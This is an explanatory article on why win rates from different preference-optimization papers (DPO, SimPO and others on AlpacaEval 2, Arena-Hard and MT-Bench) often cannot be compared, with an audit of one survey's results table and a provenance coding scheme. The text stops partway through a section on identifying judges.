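# Comparing win rates from different papers in surveys of preference optimization

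## What a win rate measures and where the numbers in surveys come from

Preference optimization is a family of methods that train a language model on judgments about which of two or more responses to a prompt is better. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned from large amounts of text and then from example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The starting model is the model just before preference optimization, including any fine-tuning it has already had. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known method, and SimPO, KTO, IPO and ORPO are related methods.

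Most papers on preference optimization report success as a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge, nearly always another language model, prefers the trained model's response to a rival response. Surveys such as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cover many methods, and anyone who writes or reads one will want to see the win rates in a single table. Whether they belong together depends on how each one was measured.

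### Preference optimization, with DPO as the example

The training data for DPO are triples: a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that an annotator preferred, and a response $y_l$ that the annotator rejected. The annotators were originally people. Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that most of the popular datasets now take their labels from a strong language model that rates other models' outputs.

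The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses such triples in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score. They then run a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), to move the language model toward high-scoring responses, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one simple loss function can replace both stages. For any reward $r$, the model that best balances reward against penalty has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

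$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log R(y) + \log Z(x)\big], \qquad R(y) = \pi(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. $Z(x)$ is too expensive to compute, but it turns out not to matter. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels, and the loss for one pair is

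$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log R(y_w) - \log R(y_l)]\big),$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function. At the first training step $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, both log-ratios are zero, and every pair contributes $\log 2$. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two ratios, and pairs that the model orders wrongly get more weight. Nothing in the formula requires the preferred response to become more likely in absolute terms. Lambert describes a common outcome in which both responses lose probability and the rejected one simply loses more.

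(The literature calls the frozen copy the "reference model". It has nothing to do with the reference outputs of a benchmark, which are the answers that a tested model has to beat.)

Variants of DPO change parts of its loss. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the frozen copy of the model, scores each response by its average log-probability per token, and requires the preferred response to lead by a set margin. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios, whereas DPO keeps widening it. KTO doesn't need pairs, and ORPO adds a comparison term to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response.

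### Why the papers rely on judged comparisons

The loss can fall during training without the model writing better answers. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives a reason specific to DPO, whose loss covers only the response pairs in the dataset. A training step can improve the ordering of those pairs while shifting probability toward other, worse responses, which the model will then produce in use.

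A summary or a piece of advice has no single correct answer to score it against. Rafailov and colleagues could measure reward directly in only one experiment, where the task was to continue film reviews with positive sentiment and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They had no such measure for summarization and dialogue, so they reported win rates, using GPT-4 in place of human raters. They also compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human raters on summaries from DPO and PPO models. GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 67 to 70 percent of judgments, depending on its instructions, while the raters agreed with each other on 65 percent.

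Zhang and Ranganath also make a theoretical case for win rates. They set two conditions on any score for a model trained on preferences. First, for a single prompt, response and rival response, the score should rise with the probability that the response wins. Second, every prompt and response should count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that only win rates, up to an increasing rescaling of the preference probability, meet both conditions. However, they take the source of the preferences as given. If people labelled the training pairs and GPT-4 judges the test, the win rate measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's responses, and how well that tracks human preference is an empirical question.

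### The win rate and its arguments

Zhang and Ranganath define the win rate as an expectation over prompts, over the tested model's responses and over its opponent's responses. A benchmark estimates that quantity from a fixed list of $N$ prompts, usually with one response from each side:

$$W(m;\, b, J, X, d) = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J\left(x_i,\; y_i^{m,d},\; y_i^{b}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the set of reference outputs, $J$ the judge, $X$ the prompt set and $d$ the decoding settings. The decoding settings cover everything about how $m$ generates its responses: temperature, sampling rule, length cap, chat template and system prompt. The judge consists of a language model, including its version, instructions and settings, and the rule that turns its verdicts into numbers. For each prompt, it returns a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is a clear win for $m$.

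That last item is easy to overlook, and five invented prompts are enough to show what it does.

| Prompt | Verdict on the tested model | Judge's probability that it is better | Plain count | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong win | 0.95 | 1 | 3 wins |
| 2 | Slight loss | 0.30 | 0 | 1 loss |
| 3 | Tie | 0.50 | 0.5 | half a win, half a loss |
| 4 | Slight win | 0.60 | 1 | 1 win |
| 5 | Slight loss | 0.40 | 0 | 1 loss |

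Counting each win as one and each tie as one half gives 2.5 out of 5, a win rate of 50 percent. Averaging the probabilities gives 2.75 out of 5, or 55 percent. If a strong preference counts as three wins, the tested model has 4.5 wins out of a total weight of 7, or 64 percent. The responses and the judge's opinions are the same in all three cases. Published benchmarks use each of these rules.

A win rate also depends on the judge's instructions, the decoding temperature and the opponent. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare DPO summaries with PPO summaries under two sets of instructions. DPO won 47 percent of the time when the instructions asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54 percent when they also asked which was more concise. Human raters preferred the DPO summaries 58 percent of the time. Temperature also affected the result. On news articles, the same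 DPO model won 36 percent of comparisons with the dataset's own summaries at temperature 0 and 31 percent at temperature 0.25. The opponent can matter most. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that one DPO model won 84 percent of summary comparisons against its own starting model and 35 percent against the summaries that human raters had preferred.

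### The common measures

AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v0.1 and MT-Bench recur throughout this literature. Meng and colleagues used all three, as did Luo and colleagues and *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025). Older results often come from the first AlpacaEval or from head-to-head tests on two datasets of human preferences.

| Measure | Prompts | Opponent | Usual judge | Reported number |
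|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | 805 general instructions | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Win rate |
| AlpacaEval 2 | The same 805 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 mostly technical queries | gpt-4-0314 | gpt-4-1106-preview | Win rate from weighted verdicts |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard split | 500 coding and mathematics queries | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | Win rate from weighted verdicts |
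| MT-Bench | 80 questions in eight categories | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Average rating from 1 to 10 |
| TL;DR summarization | Reddit posts | Summaries from the dataset, or the starting model's | Differs by paper | Win rate |
| Anthropic-HH dialogue | User queries | The preferred response in the dataset, or the starting model's | Differs by paper | Win rate |

In both versions of AlpacaEval, the judge sees the two responses in random order, and two identical responses earn half a win each. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the first version has GPT-4 rank the two responses, while the second computes a preference between 0 and 1 from the probabilities that GPT-4 Turbo assigns to its possible verdicts. A score of 50 on AlpacaEval 2 therefore means that GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, rates a model's responses as equal to its own on average. The program accepts a file of finished responses,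 so whoever generated them chose the temperature and any length cap.

Arena-Hard takes its queries from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, sorted 200,000 of these queries into about 4,000 topics and had a language model check each query against seven criteria, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. The benchmark's 500 queries are two from each of 250 high-scoring topics. According to Arena, the organisation behind the website, the judge in v0.1 first writes its own answer to the query and then picks one of five labels, ranging from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. It does this twice per query, with the order of the responses reversed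 the second time, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. A Bradley–Terry fit converts these judgments into a win rate against gpt-4-0314.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), a study of the v2.0 release, explains that the weights behind that fit are the ones in the last column of the toy example. The hard split of v2.0 has 253 coding and 247 mathematics prompts. The release's documentation names Gemini 2.5 as the official judge, with an adjustment for style, and offers GPT-4.1 as an alternative, so a win rate labelled v2.0 could have come from either judge.

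MT-Bench is on this list only because survey tables so often include it. Its judge rates a single answer without comparing it to another, so there is no win rate. Its scores also tend to be close together. In the results Meng and colleagues report for a fine-tuned Mistral-7B base model, DPO and SimPO both score 7.3 with GPT-4 as judge, while their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are 15.1 and 21.5 percent. Li and colleagues measured the share of pairs among 20 leading chatbots that each benchmark could separate with non-overlapping confidence intervals. The share was 23 percent for MT-Bench, 83 percent for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 87 percent for Arena-Hard.

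The two head-to-head tests come from the DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO won about 61 percent of comparisons with the reference summaries on TL;DR, and PPO won 57 percent, both at temperature 0. The tests have no official judge, and Luo and colleagues used GPT-5-mini. In their 2026 paper, DPO's win rates range from 11 percent on AlpacaEval 2 to 84 percent against the starting model on TL;DR. A survey column headed "DPO, win rate" could contain either number.

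### The length-controlled win rate

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and model builders found that they could raise a model's score by making it wordier. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9 percent when it was told to be concise and 64.3 percent when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

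Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt from three terms:

$$q = \text{logistic}\Big( \underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b} \tanh\Big(\tfrac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}} \Big).$$

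The model term is the overall advantage of the tested model $m$ over the reference $b$, whatever the prompt and whatever the lengths.

The length term divides the difference in length between the two responses, $z_m$ and $z_b$, by the standard deviation of that difference. The $\tanh$ function flattens the effect of large differences, since an answer five times too long gains little over one three times too long. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect for this model.

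The instruction term accounts for prompts that are harder or easier for the reference. Each prompt has one difficulty value $\gamma_x$, which all models on the leaderboard share, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ measures how strongly the tested model's results depend on it. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once, from all models together, and then fit the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the existing scores.

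To get the length-controlled (LC) win rate, they set the length difference to zero. The middle term vanishes, and the score is the average over prompts of what is left:

$$W^{\text{LC}} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{logistic}\big(\Delta\theta + \gamma_{x_i}\,\Delta\psi\big),$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is short for $\theta_m - \theta_b$ and $\Delta\psi$ for $\psi_m - \psi_b$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has $\theta_m - \theta_b = -1$ and $\phi_{m,b} = 0.8$, that its answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference, and that the instruction term is zero. The regression predicts a preference of logistic$(-1 + 0.8 \times 0.76)$, about 40 percent. Without the length term, it predicts logistic$(-1)$, about 27 percent. The length term accounts for the difference of 13 percentage points.

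On real models, the shift goes both ways. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers are a little over half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, rises from 15.8 to 30.2 percent. A DPO-trained Mistral model from the company Snorkel, with answers 28 percent longer than GPT-4 Turbo's, falls from 34.9 to 30.0 percent. The gap between the concise and the wordy GPT-4 Turbo narrows, with win rates of 41.9 and 51.6 percent.

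An LC win rate is thus a prediction about answers that nobody generated. It relies on the assumptions that length adds to the log-odds as the middle term describes and that length should be removed from the comparison. A model that writes more because it explains more may lose credit for the explanation along with the padding. The correction also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only the good ones whole. Without a penalty on the length coefficient, the regression attributed the losses to short length and raised the score from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. They added the penalty, which lowered the score to 12.2 percent.

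The main evidence for the LC win rate is its agreement with Chatbot Arena. Dubois and colleagues found that the rank correlation between AlpacaEval 2 and the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 once they controlled for length. This early 2024 result is based on 38 chatbots scored on both, and a bootstrap test of the improvement gave a p-value of 0.07. Li and colleagues got 0.92 for the same measure, using the 20 top Arena models that were also on the AlpacaEval leaderboard in April 2024. Papers on preference optimization cite the 0.98 to justify their choice of metric, but they compare versions of one 7- or 8-billion-parameter model that differ only in the loss function and often score within a few points of each other. The metric can correlate highly with the Arena across varied chatbots and still agree poorly with it on such similar models, and neither study tested that case.

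### Three claims a reader may take from a table

The main results table in the SimPO paper is typical of what surveys draw on. It lists the starting model and about nine methods in each of four set-ups. Later papers also copy figures from it. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025), for example, does so for DPO, IPO, CPO and KTO. A reader can draw three claims from such numbers, and each claim needs different support.

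One claim is that one model is better than another. Meng and colleagues list length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 44.7 percent for a SimPO-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 40.5 percent for Claude 3 Opus. Taken literally, this means the smaller model did better than Claude against GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 805 prompts, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo and adjusted for length. Nobody compared the two models' answers directly. The claim is about finished models, so how they were trained doesn't matter, but it applies only to these prompts, this opponent and this judge.

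Win rates are also used to claim that one training method is better than another, which is usually what a survey is after. That claim requires the methods to have had the same starting model and comparable data. SimPO scored higher than DPO from both starting models, with 21.5 percent LC against 15.1 from the fine-tuned Mistral-7B base model and 32.1 against 26.8 from Mistral-7B-Instruct. But a survey that took SimPO's number from the first set-up and DPO's from the second would show DPO ahead by about five points. Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. If that is right, a table that mixes starting models will mostly rank starting models. The choice of benchmark can also change the order within a single set-up. On Arena-Hard, with Mistral-7B-Instruct, another method, CPO, scored 22.6 and SimPO 21.0.

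The remaining claim is that a method improves a given starting model by a certain amount. That amount is the difference between the model's scores before and after training, measured under the same conditions. SimPO raised the LC win rate of the fine-tuned Mistral base model by 13.1 points from 8.4, and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct by 15.0 points from 17.1. It raised Gemma-2-9B-it by 21.3 points, from 51.1 to 72.4. Readers can't calculate this gain if a survey reports only the 72.4. Part of Gemma's larger gain may be due to the data, because Meng and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to pick the preferred responses in its training data.

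## Tracing each number in a survey table to its source

A survey table usually gives a method, a model, a citation and a number. To compare two of the numbers, a reader has to open the paper cited for each one and find the number itself, the table and column it comes from, the exact starting model, and whether the authors ran the evaluation or took the result from somebody else.

The 72.4 percent for SimPO on Gemma-2-9B-it is easy to trace. Meng and colleagues list it in an appendix, in the column for LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2. They trained the model from Google's released Gemma-2-9B-it and scored it themselves. The score comes from the best of three runs that differ only in learning rate, and the other two scored 71.7 and 71.0.

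Papers change after they first appear, so a survey row labeled "SimPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct" could refer to either of two runs. Meng and colleagues posted the SimPO paper in May 2024 and reported a second run on that model in July. In the first run, the ranking model PairRM had picked the preferred responses in the training data, and the LC win rate was 44.7 percent. In the second, a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, had picked them, and the LC win rate was 53.7 percent.

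Two tables in the same version of a paper can also disagree. In the main results of the SimPO paper, for the fine-tuned Mistral base model, the comparison methods RRHF and CPO have Arena-Hard win rates of 5.8 and 6.9 percent. In the appendix table that adds confidence intervals, these two numbers are swapped. A third method, R-DPO, has 8.0 percent in one table and 9.9 percent in the other. An auditor who records only "SimPO paper" as the source will not be able to explain such a difference later.

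### Auditing a table from January 2026

Raheja and Pochhi (2026) wrote *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* to tell practitioners which preference method to use. They put their results in one table of nine rows, seven for a model they call Llama-3-8B and two for Gemma-2-9B-it. The columns cover AlpacaEval 2 (LC), MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, training cost and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems scored by the share answered correctly. They describe no training or evaluation of their own, so every number should come from another source.

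In the Gemma rows, SimPO's LC win rate of 72.4 and Arena-Hard win rate of 59.1 both match the SimPO paper. The survey also lists an MT-Bench score of 8.5, but the paper reports no MT-Bench result for Gemma. It does report a GSM8K result of 88.0 percent, where the survey has a dash.

The other Gemma row is for WPO, a variant of DPO that gives more weight to response pairs the model would be likely to produce itself. Its LC win rate of 76.7 matches the one in *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). But *WPO* reports results for its Gemma model only on AlpacaEval 2, and does not use Arena-Hard for any model. The survey's MT-Bench score of 8.6 and Arena-Hard win rate of 62.3 therefore cannot come from the paper it cites. They might come from a leaderboard or a model's download page, but Raheja and Pochhi cite neither.

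The Llama rows take longer to trace. The SimPO paper has results for six of the seven, so it is the natural place to look. Meng and colleagues used Llama 3 in two set-ups, which they call Base and Instruct. In Base, they fine-tuned Meta's pretrained 8B model on UltraChat, a public set of conversations, before preference optimization. In Instruct, they started from Meta's chat model. The table below shows the survey's figures beside theirs.

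| Method | Date of the work cited in the survey | LC: survey | LC: Base | LC: Instruct | Arena-Hard: survey | Arena-Hard: Base | Arena-Hard: Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No citation | 15.2 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 18.3 | 3.3 | 22.3 |
| PPO | 2022 | 28.4 | None | None | 31.2 | None | None |
| DPO | May 2023 | 25.1 | 18.2 | 40.3 | 27.8 | 15.9 | 32.6 |
| IPO | October 2023 | 24.8 | 14.4 | 35.6 | 26.9 | 17.8 | 30.5 |
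| KTO | February 2024 | 23.6 | 14.2 | 33.1 | 25.4 | 12.5 | 26.4 |
| ORPO | March 2024 | 26.3 | 12.2 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 10.8 | 25.8 |
| SimPO | May 2024 | 31.5 | 22.0 | 44.7 | 34.1 | 23.4 | 33.8 |

The papers that Raheja and Pochhi cite for PPO, DPO and IPO could not have reported AlpacaEval 2 scores when they came out, because the benchmark depends on a GPT-4 Turbo model that OpenAI released in November 2023. Their PPO citation is the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and their DPO and IPO citations are papers from May and October 2023. The KTO and ORPO papers appeared in February and March 2024, before Meta released Llama 3 and Dubois and colleagues published the LC win rate, both in April. Authors sometimes add results to a preprint later, as Meng and colleagues did, so an auditor should also open the latest version of each paper before giving up on a row.

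The starting model's name can also make a number hard to trace. "Llama-3-8B" could refer to Meta's pretrained model, a fine-tuned version of it, or Meta's chat model. Meng and colleagues measured LC win rates of 6.2 percent for the fine-tuned version and 26.0 percent for the chat model, a gap of almost 20 points before they applied any preference optimization. The survey's baseline of 15.2 percent matches neither figure.

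None of the survey's other figures in these columns match the SimPO paper either, even in the SimPO row, where the cited paper does contain Llama 3 results. The SimPO paper reports LC win rates of 22.0, 44.7 and 53.7 for SimPO, and 38.8 and 44.6 at lower learning rates, but not the survey's 31.5. All six of the survey's LC figures that can be compared fall between the Base and Instruct values, but they are not averages of the two, which would be about 29 for DPO and 20 for ORPO.

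Searching the SimPO paper for the digits alone would have given false matches. The survey's Arena-Hard figure for ORPO, 28.5, appears in the paper as ORPO's length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The survey's LC figure for SimPO, 31.5, appears there as the GSM8K accuracy of a SimPO-trained model. A paper with several hundred numbers will contain such matches by chance, so a match counts only if the method, model and column also agree.

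The differences between rows don't carry over either. ORPO is 1.2 points ahead of DPO in the survey, but in the SimPO paper it is 6.0 points behind in the Base set-up and 11.8 behind in Instruct. The survey has SimPO 6.4 points ahead of DPO. This matches the largest lead Meng and colleagues report on AlpacaEval 2, but they measured that lead with Mistral. With Llama 3, SimPO led by 3.8 points in Base and 4.4 in Instruct.

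The SimPO paper has no PPO result to compare with, because Meng and colleagues left that comparison to future work. Elsewhere in their text, Raheja and Pochhi discuss two 2024 studies of PPO and DPO, one by Xu and colleagues and one by Ivison and colleagues. Those would be the next papers to check, although the row cites a different paper.

The GSM8K column differs most, even in the direction of the change. In the survey, every method raises Llama 3's mathematics accuracy slightly above the SFT baseline, and SimPO raises it from 72.1 to 73.9 percent. In the SimPO paper, SimPO lowers it from 46.3 to 31.5 percent in the Base set-up and from 68.7 to 50.7 in the Instruct set-up. DPO, IPO and KTO also lower it in both, while ORPO raises it in Base and lowers it in Instruct. Zhou and colleagues also found that GSM8K accuracy fell below the SFT level in every setting they tried. The survey's baseline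 of 72.1 doesn't help identify the model, because GSM8K accuracy depends on the test procedure. For the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues report 68.7 percent under one procedure and 78.5 under another, and Zhou and colleagues report 75.8.

MT-Bench scores are so close together that a match to one decimal place is weak evidence of where a number came from. Raheja and Pochhi also don't name the judge, which can change the score by more than a point. Meng and colleagues scored the untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 6.9 with GPT-4 Turbo and 8.1 with GPT-4.

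The survey's cost column is easier to trace. It lists SimPO at 1.2 times SFT and DPO at 1.5 times. The ratio between the two matches the SimPO paper, in which SimPO took about 20 percent less time to train than DPO.

The Llama figures could still be correct measurements of some model, but a reader cannot tell which model, judge or training data they belong to, and so cannot apply any of the later checks to them.

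### From the table to the recommendation

Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO as the default "for most practitioners with moderate compute and reasonable preference data", citing its simplicity, stability and performance. To support the performance claim, they present this table, the only one in the survey with results, and cite Meng and colleagues for the statement that SimPO consistently outperforms DPO. Among the Llama rows, SimPO ranks first on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, and second on GSM8K to PPO, which the table lists at four to eight times the cost of SFT. A practitioner who reads only the table would therefore see almost no reason to choose another method.

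The traceable evidence supports a weaker version of this. Meng and colleagues found a higher LC win rate for SimPO than for DPO in all four of their main set-ups. They also found the loss in mathematics, which the survey's table reverses. SimPO's advantage on measures other than LC win rate shrank when they improved the training data. In the July 2024 runs with ArmoRM, SimPO and DPO had the same raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, 47.5 percent, and on Arena-Hard IPO scored 36.6 and SimPO 36.5. On MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge, SimPO scored 8.0, the lowest of the nine methods. Given these figures, someone with good preference data and a strong chat model who also cares about mathematics could reasonably choose another method.

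### How other surveys present results

A survey can avoid having to trace numbers by measuring everything again. Liu, Fang and colleagues did this in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, where they trained and scored variants of DPO themselves, which means the source of each number is known. However, their benchmarks measure accuracy, so their results cannot replace a table of win rates.

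Other surveys compare the methods' designs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes three such surveys. Wang and colleagues (2024) classify methods by how they handle reward modelling, feedback, reinforcement learning and optimization. Winata and colleagues use a simpler taxonomy, and Xiao and colleagues group work on DPO by research question. A design comparison can contain mistakes too, but a reader can check most of it against the published loss functions without knowing anything about judges or starting models.

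A cited number may also measure something different from what its column heading says. Sharma, Mehta and Raina (2025), in *RLHF*, review Align-Pro, a method that trains a small model to rewrite prompts and leaves the main language model unchanged. Under the heading "Win-Rate", their table gives 100 percent for full fine-tuning with PPO, 92 percent for Align-Pro and 77 percent for a simple prompt search. The text explains that Align-Pro reached 92 percent *of the win rate* of the fully fine-tuned model, so the 100 percent doesn't mean that the PPO model won on every prompt. If PPO's actual win rate was 60 percent, Align-Pro's was about 55, and if PPO's was 90, Align-Pro's was about 83. The table doesn't give PPO's actual win rate, so readers can't convert the other figures to actual win rates.

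That row is also hard to trace. Sharma and colleagues cite Align-Pro with a different subtitle from the paper's own. *Align-Pro* (2025) reports a win rate against a baseline without fine-tuning, which is neither a benchmark win rate nor a share of PPO's win rate. The survey's compute figures are also inconsistent. The text gives eight times less compute than full fine-tuning and, a little later, 8 GPU-hours against 512, which is 64 times less. The table gives 32 GPU-hours against 512, or 16 times less.

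Another table in the same survey covers Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and according to its heading gives win rates against an earlier fine-tuned version, Aya-8B-SFT. The table lists Aya-23-8B at "54.4% (+54.4pp)" and Aya-8B-SFT at 45.6 percent. A gain of 54.4 percentage points would require a baseline of zero, and Aya-8B-SFT compared with itself should score about 50. The two win rates add up to exactly 100, as they would if they came from a single head-to-head comparison between the models. In that case, Aya-23-8B leads by 8.8 points.

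Reference lists need checking too. Sharma and colleagues give the correct title for the DPO paper, but the three co-authors they list with Rafailov did not write it.

### Copied baselines

When researchers propose a new method, they compare it with older ones, called baselines. Training and scoring every baseline on several models is expensive, so they often reuse published results. A copied baseline is a baseline result that researchers took from an earlier paper and did not measure again.

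*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) proposes LARPO, a method that trains in several rounds on ranked lists of responses, and compares it with eight methods from the SimPO paper (Meng and colleagues), including DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. Jin and colleagues state that they copied the AlpacaEval 2 results for all eight from that paper. For a second benchmark, MixEval, they scored the models that Meng and colleagues had released. The DPO row for the Mistral base model therefore has a copied LC win rate, 15.1 percent, next to a MixEval score of 0.686 that Jin and colleagues measured.

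The LARPO paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 38.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2. That figure equals the average relative gain of one LARPO variant over SimPO, across raw and length-controlled win rates on two Mistral models. All four SimPO win rates in that calculation are copied, so the paper's main claim depends on them.

Context can also be lost when results are copied from one paper to another. Jin and colleagues list LLM-Blender, the family that includes PairRM, as the reward model for all eight baselines. But Meng and colleagues used PairRM only for the Instruct set-ups. In the Base set-ups, they trained on existing preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

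Some papers use different rules for different baselines. *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* (2024) describes retraining DPO and SimPO and using the published AlpacaEval 2 score wherever the new one was lower. It takes all its ORPO and KTO scores from published results. Taking the higher score protects DPO and SimPO from a poor rerun, but it also pushes their scores up. If two measurements of a model have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.4 points each, the higher one will overstate the true score by about 0.8 points on average. Survey writers who copy such a row cannot tell which of the two measurements it contains unless the paper marks them.

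*Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (October 2026) compares its method directly with SimPO and treats this as an indirect comparison with every other method in the SimPO paper. It reports AlpacaEval 2 results twice, once with the original judge and once, marked by an asterisk, with a Llama model as judge. A survey that dropped the asterisk would present results from two different judges as the same measure.

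Authors don't always label copied results in the table itself, but matching decimals can reveal them. In *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024), the SimPO row for Mistral-7B-Instruct lists accuracies of 66.89, 85.95, 68.40, 76.32 and 35.25 percent on five tests. The SimPO paper has the same five numbers in the same order. Separate evaluations are unlikely to agree to two decimal places on all five. *Triple Preference Optimization* confirms in a note that its values for these tests come from the SimPO paper, but its Arena-Hard results are new, with GPT-4o as the judge.

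When papers copy results from one another, it is hard to count how much evidence there is. The 15.1 percent win rate for DPO on the Mistral base model appears in the SimPO paper and again in the LARPO paper. If ten papers contained this number, it would still come from one trained model, one set of 805 responses and one run of the judge, but a survey might mistake the identical numbers for agreement among ten studies. If that DPO run was badly tuned, DPO would look weak in all ten papers, and pooling their results would hide the problem.

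Zhou and colleagues also measured DPO, starting, like Meng and colleagues, from a Mistral-7B base model fine-tuned with the recipe of Zephyr, an open chat model. The two starting models were separate but had similar LC win rates, 9.5 percent for Zhou and colleagues and 8.4 percent for Meng and colleagues. Over five training runs, Zhou and colleagues got an average of 20.6 percent for DPO, 5.5 points above the widely copied figure from Meng and colleagues. They also rescored the SimPO model that Meng and colleagues had released and got 21.5 percent, exactly the published result. SimPO's lead over DPO is therefore 6.4 points if a survey uses the DPO score from Meng and colleagues, and 0.9 points if it uses the one from Zhou and colleagues.

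### A provenance code

Compilers can show where each number came from by giving it one of four codes. Each number needs its own code because the LARPO paper and the survey by Raheja and Pochhi both have rows in which neighbouring cells have different origins.

| Code | Meaning | What to record with it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The compiler of the table generated the responses and ran the evaluation | Whether the compiler trained the model or downloaded it, and the full set-up | A survey that scores a released SimPO model again |
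| Measured in the cited paper | The number is in the cited paper, for that method, starting model and column, and its authors ran the evaluation | Version of the paper, table, column and exact starting model | SimPO on Gemma-2-9B-it, 72.4 LC |
| Copied | The number is in the cited paper, but its authors took it from an earlier one | The earlier paper, with the same details | DPO on the Mistral base model, 15.1 LC, in the LARPO paper |
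| Untraceable | The number is not in the cited paper, or there is no citation | Which papers and versions the compiler searched | WPO on Gemma-2-9B-it, 62.3 on Arena-Hard |

Excluding the MT-Bench and training cost columns, the table by Raheja and Pochhi has 25 results. The two results for SimPO on Gemma and the LC win rate for WPO count as measured in the cited paper. The other 22 are untraceable unless a later version of one of the cited papers contains them. They include all 21 Llama results among the 25, and therefore every number in the table's comparison of SimPO with DPO.

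The compiler can then check the judge, reference outputs and training set-up for numbers with the first two codes. If a number was copied, the compiler should go back to the original paper, cite it instead and count the result once. The compiler should leave out any number that can't be traced, even if that leaves a gap in the table. Zhou and colleagues left similar gaps, giving no results for ORPO, KTO and SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with their off-the-shelf training data, because no official models were available and they weren't sure they could tune their own versions well enough for a fair comparison.

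## Checking which judge produced the number

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1 share a default judge, the GPT-4 Turbo model gpt-4-1106-preview, but authors can use a different judge and still report the result under the benchmark's name. Most have had to since March 2026 because OpenAI has shut that model down. Even after tracing a number to the paper that measured it, a reader therefore has to check which judge compared the responses.

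### What identifies a judge

Two win rates come from the same judge only if five things match.

| Part of the judge | What to record | How it can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The dated name of the model | "GPT-4 Turbo" can mean at least three models |
| Prompt | The criteria, and any steps the judge must take first | Arena-Hard has the judge write its own answer before comparing |
| Output format | Reasoning followed by a verdict, or a verdict alone | A judge that gives only a label may call more ties |
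| Answer order | Fixed, random, or both orders for every pair | AlpacaEval randomizes the order, and Arena-Hard uses both |
| Verdict scoring | The value of ties and strong preferences, any adjustment for length or style, and the treatment of unreadable verdicts | Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as three wins |

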